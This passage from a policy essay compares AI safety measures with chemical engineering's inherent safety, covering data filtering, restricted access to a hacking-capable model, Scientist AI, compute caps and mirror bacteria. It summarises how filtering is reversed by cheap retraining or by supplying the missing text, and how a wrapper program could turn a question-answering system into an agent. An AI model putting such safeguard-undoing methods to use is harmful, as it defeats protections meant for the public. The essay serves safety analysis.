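A limit, like a standard, can be too easy to meet. A company could set its claim limit too high, or keep the limit strict but underestimate the hazard. A safety margin would help, and the EU's code of practice requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often omit it. A limit that is too strict delays useful models whose safeguards would have worked. Both errors are easier to correct if someone outside the company can examine the evidence and change the limit, as Britain's nuclear regulator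 can for software.

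## Reducing the hazard itself in AI

A developer that cannot show that its safeguards reduce risk enough can try to make the model itself less dangerous. Chemical engineers take a similar approach, called inherent safety, when they remove or reduce a hazard instead of adding protection against it. Trevor Kletz, the British chemical engineer who developed the idea, summed it up as "what you don't have, can't leak".

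### Kletz's methods

Engineers began to study systematically how to reduce hazards themselves after an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974, according to Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants*. Plants of that type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure because most of the raw material passed through unchanged and had to be recycled. Ten years later, methyl isocyanate, an intermediate product, leaked at Bhopal, India. Storing it was convenient but not essential, and many companies drastically cut their stocks after the disaster.

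The table pairs Kletz's main methods with their nearest equivalents for a model.

| Method | Example from chemical engineering | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Pump lime into a column, so that nobody has to open a hatch through which ammonia can escape | Leave out a dangerous ability, or do not build the model |
| Use less of it | Run a reaction through a long, thin tube instead of a large vessel | Train with less computing power |
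| Substitute something milder | Purify helium with silica gel, which cannot burn, instead of carbon | Use a narrow model, or one that only answers questions |
| Limit the effects | Restrict the energy available to a reaction | Restrict how fast the model can run |

Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from passive protection, which works without being turned on. A water spray against fire is active protection because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a worker may remove it for maintenance and not put it back. Neither failure matters if the plant uses a material that cannot burn.

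By this standard, most AI safeguards are added to a hazard without removing it. A model's trained refusals are rather like insulation, since further training can remove them.

Even in chemistry, inherently safer designs spread slowly. Kletz describes a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but very few plants used it. The saving was a small part of a project's total cost, and managers did not want to risk a delay with unfamiliar technology. AI developers have a stronger reason to hesitate, because a model with less knowledge or less computing power behind it is usually less useful, whereas a small reactor can often make as much product as a large one.

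### Removing knowledge from the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when they learn to predict text. A developer can therefore try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing text about it from the training data beforehand.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They wanted to keep biology that could bear on weapons out of the training data, and measured the result with harmless stand-in questions. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored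 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the stand-in questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has the model's weights and retrains it on the missing material. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). O'Brien and colleagues add that this amount is not very large in absolute terms, and that their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

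Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100 in computing time. This assumes the attacker already has suitable training text, which could be harder to obtain. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset was fairly harmless.

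Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data are easier to find. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. In the largest model, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, while results for other proteins stayed the same. Most of the drop was in the virus family that includes HIV, with almost none in the family that includes influenza.

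Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its lost performance in 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. This took three to six times as much computing as retraining a model slightly more than a fifth as large, so the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued, undoing the filter in a model 100 times larger would cost only about $5,000 to $8,000.

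Filtering training data more precisely can remove more of a capability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

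The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions but did as well as before on other subjects, including biology. It was also ten times more resistant to retraining than a model treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a chosen field quite cleanly. But the medical stand-in also shows the drawback of filtering, since a model that knows no medicine cannot help a doctor.

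Someone can also supply the missing knowledge while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. No defence they tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the same limit for any method applied only during training, because a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned.

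O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right text may not need the model. That is persuasive when someone needs one fact from one paper, but less so when a capable model can find, compare and apply hundreds of papers, which is much of what makes these models useful to researchers.

The safety gained from filtering therefore depends on who holds the weights. If a company keeps them private, an attacker has to steal the model before retraining it, and the stolen copy is less immediately dangerous than an unfiltered one. If the weights are public, the remaining barriers are the training data and some skill. In both cases, filtering is less durable than removing hydrogen sulphide from a plant's fuel gas, which an intruder could not reverse with $80.

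### Skills that no filter can single out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Similar experiments with toxic language had disappointing results, perhaps because a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. Hacking skill is difficult to filter out for another reason, which became clear in April 2026.

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked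 Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without help. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws, since a programmer must find and understand a flaw before repairing it. A filter that removed this ability would also have to remove much of the model's programming skill.

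The central difficulty with inherent safety for AI is that the hazard can be the product, a problem chemical engineers also face. A refinery can keep less petrol on site, but its customers need petrol that burns. Kletz's best examples concern materials that nobody wanted for their own sake, such as a solvent or a stored intermediate. Some dangerous knowledge in biology may be like that, because most chatbot users never need to know how to make a virus spread more easily. The ability to find flaws in software is much more like petrol, because users want the same ability that makes it hazardous.

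If the dangerous part of a model can be separated from the rest, a developer could reserve it for a few users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when a trusted person is using it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates the knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. Vetted researchers could then use the complete model, and everyone else a safer version without that part. Both methods reduce the hazard for most users, but a skill built from general reasoning may not fit into a database or a small set of parameters.

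### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview rather than removing the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. It did not plan to release the model generally and said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

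The restriction had measurable benefits. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Once they repair a flaw, no attacker can exploit it with any model. But repairs are slow. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by then, and Anthropic later described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

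Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat also got around the restriction and accessed the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group used leaked information about the company's habits to guess where the model was located. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access.

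A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that each organisation has a 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in, an invented figure, and that these leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is:

50 organisations: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

200 organisations: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partners, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. More partners can repair more software, but adding them also increases exposure.

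Restricting access is therefore not inherent safety in Kletz's sense. Like a fence around a plant, it reduces the number of people near the hazard but leaves the hazard unchanged. Anthropic still held the weights, and a thief who copied them would have had the model's full ability. Keeping control of the weights does let a developer or a government reverse a decision about access, which is impossible once the weights are public. The US government later used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two successor models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved.

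Competition also limits how long a restriction is useful. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best private models of four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, the lag was almost seven months. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If the newer lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

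Anthropic ended the strictest phase itself. On 2 June, it said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, but it did not explain in either statement what had changed. In its documentation for the new models, Anthropic called breaking the hacking safeguards extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

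The current versions, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic blocks or limits risky uses of Fable. The public can therefore now use, behind safeguards, a model with a greater underlying hazard than the one that was too hazardous for general release in April. Whether that is acceptable depends again on how much credit the safeguards deserve.

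### Milder kinds of system

Another of Kletz's methods is to replace a hazardous material with a less hazardous one. Similarly, a narrow AI model could replace a general one for many tasks. A program that only reads X-rays, for example, cannot plan a cyberattack. But the replacement reduces the hazard only if the narrow model's own ability is less dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised biological models could help someone design dangerous new pathogens. These models are also small and easy to modify, and their developers usually publish the weights.

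In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more general substitute called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would indicate how uncertain their results are. Asked about a disease, an AI agent might order materials and run experiments, while Scientist AI would estimate the chance that a treatment works and leave the rest to people.

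Goals might still develop by accident during training. To reduce that risk, Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it does not depend on what happens when the system interacts with the world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would follow in an imagined situation. They foresee the system helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents that other people build, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely.

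The design addresses the danger that an AI system will pursue its own ends, which is a large part of Bengio's concern. It does much less to prevent misuse. A system without goals can still give a correct answer to someone who wants to make a weapon, so it would also need dangerous knowledge filtered out or safeguards added. When the system is used to check other systems, it is itself an added safeguard, and its developer would need evidence of how often it misses a problem.

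A short program could also easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. It would ask the system which step is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. The user would then have an agent that acts on very good advice. Bengio and colleagues could make this harder by limiting the questions the system accepts, but that limit is another safeguard that someone may get around.

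Customers may prefer agents, because a company pays more for a system that fixes its software than for one that estimates whether a repair would work. If developers sell Scientist AI alongside agents, the hazard remains, just as a plant that still purifies helium with carbon is no safer for having silica gel in the storeroom. Unlike data filtering, Scientist AI is a research proposal and has not yet been tested on models of comparable ability.

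### Limits on what anyone builds

A safer design helps little if rivals keep building the dangerous one, so some proposals would limit all developers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a table that borrowed Anthropic's safety levels and attached legal duties to them. A system could reach the upper levels through its abilities or through the amount of computation used to train it, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

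At ASL-3, triggered by 10²⁶ FLOP, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training. Before release, authorities would also have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level. This is closer to IEC 61508 than most company frameworks are, because it starts from a tolerable risk chosen by someone other than the developer.

ASL-4 is the highest level in the institute's table. It is triggered by 10²⁷ FLOP or by the potential to lead to AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable mental work. An international agency would approve the training plan. Before release, the agency would also have to certify a formal proof that the model is controllable, secure, robust to misuse and aligned with human values, and that nobody can remove its kill switch. Each property must be defined exactly before it can be proved,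 and nobody has an exact definition of human values. Although the institute wrote the requirement as a safety standard, it would in effect ban release until someone solves that problem.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, made the ban explicit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025). He proposes fixed caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. A system running at the second cap would take about 116 days to use as much computation as the training cap allows. The highest of his risk tiers covers any system above either cap. Training or using such a system would be illegal until an international agreement raised the cap.

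Governments would enforce the caps, partly through the chips. The online edition of *Keep the Future Human* describes "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. It also describes a speed limit that stops a model from running faster than a regulator allows. The speed limit is perhaps the closest measure in this field to Kletz's idea of restricting the energy available to a reaction, because it would limit the damage a model could do before people could respond.

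The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably. Early signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI.

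| Proposal | What it limits | Who would enforce it | What would allow more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Release above 10²⁷ FLOP or near expert-level general AI | International agency | A formal proof of safety |
| Aguirre, revised 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Governments, partly through chips | An international agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |

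None of these has legal force, though one of the bills before Congress would let a federal centre limit how fast capabilities grow.

The most common objection to compute caps is that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. A fixed cap also weakens with time. In the example that Anthropic uses to explain its research threshold, algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After five years at that rate, the same amount of computing would achieve much more:

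3⁵ = 243

A model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would then take about 4 × 10²⁴, far below the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to limit models to the same level of ability, and each reduction would affect more companies.

Some dangerous models are far below the compute cap. By a standard rule of thumb, the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 180,000 times less than Aguirre allows. A compute cap targets very general and powerful systems and leaves narrow hazards in biology to other rules. The institute's table covers these hazards somewhat better, because a model's abilities alone can place it in the upper levels.

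Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve. A cluster that can train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in 116 days is very large and would be difficult to hide. With algorithms 243 times as efficient, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under 12 hours, or one 243 times smaller could do it in 116 days. Attested training can prove what a participating chip did, but governments would also have to find the chips outside the scheme. The cap on running speed also needs a rule for groups of models, since a developer could connect a thousand systems that each stay below it.

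The statement avoids these problems by naming the capability itself, but it gives no way to tell when a company has broken the ban. Its condition for lifting the ban is also hard to satisfy, because scientists would have to agree about the safety of systems that nobody is allowed to build, using only theory and evidence from weaker models. The signatories may well accept that. Anyone who proposes a new reactor design faces a similar burden, though engineers understand reactors much better.

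Finally, a ban gives up benefits. If a cap had prevented Anthropic from training Mythos Preview, the partners would have found far fewer of those 10,000 flaws, and somebody less careful might have found them later. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects AI tools to remain an enormous industry under his caps, since smaller models would still need a great deal of hardware. He may be right about revenue, but smaller models might miss cures that a more capable general system would find. A country acting alone would also lose these benefits while its rivals continued, as a single company does when it stops.

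### Level 4 laboratories and mirror bacteria

Biology is a test case for whether a field can decide not to build something. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, the scale on which Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels. Level 4, the highest, covers agents such as the Ebola virus. Staff at that level wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

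In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which they thought biosafety level 4 could not make safe. The proteins and DNA of all known life have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses that normally infect bacteria probably could not infect it either. The scientists thought creating one was at least a decade away.

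The scientists also considered containment. Biologists could, for example, make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. But accidents happen even in the best laboratories, and someone who wanted to cause harm could engineer the dependence away. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, rather than asking for a stricter biosafety level. The recommendation covered bacteria with built-in containment and would stand unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria.

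Their reasoning closely follows the argument for a ceiling, since they turned to reducing the hazard itself once they judged that no containment would be enough. The comparison with AI holds well in part, because escaped bacteria and published weights both spread in copies that nobody can recall, so a single failure may be permanent. In both cases, stopping is easiest before the first bacterium or model is made.

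Few people would lose much if mirror life never existed, although several of the scientists had worked towards it themselves. Its most promising use is in medicines, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, but chemists can make those molecules without making a living cell. The scientists could therefore reject the organism and keep most of its value. AI developers have no such clean way to separate the benefits of hacking ability or general reasoning from the dangers, and companies have already invested vast sums in the next generation of models.

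A mirror bacterium is also easy to define, and building one would take years of deliberate effort that colleagues could notice. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, may differ from its harmless predecessor only in scale and many small improvements.

Biologists could also use chemistry and immunology to work out most of the danger without having the organism. Anthropic, by contrast, measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview only once it had a model to test. A rule against building something has to apply before the thing exists, when nobody can yet test its abilities. Developers do know in advance how much computing power they plan to use, which is the best argument for compute caps, even though they track danger poorly.
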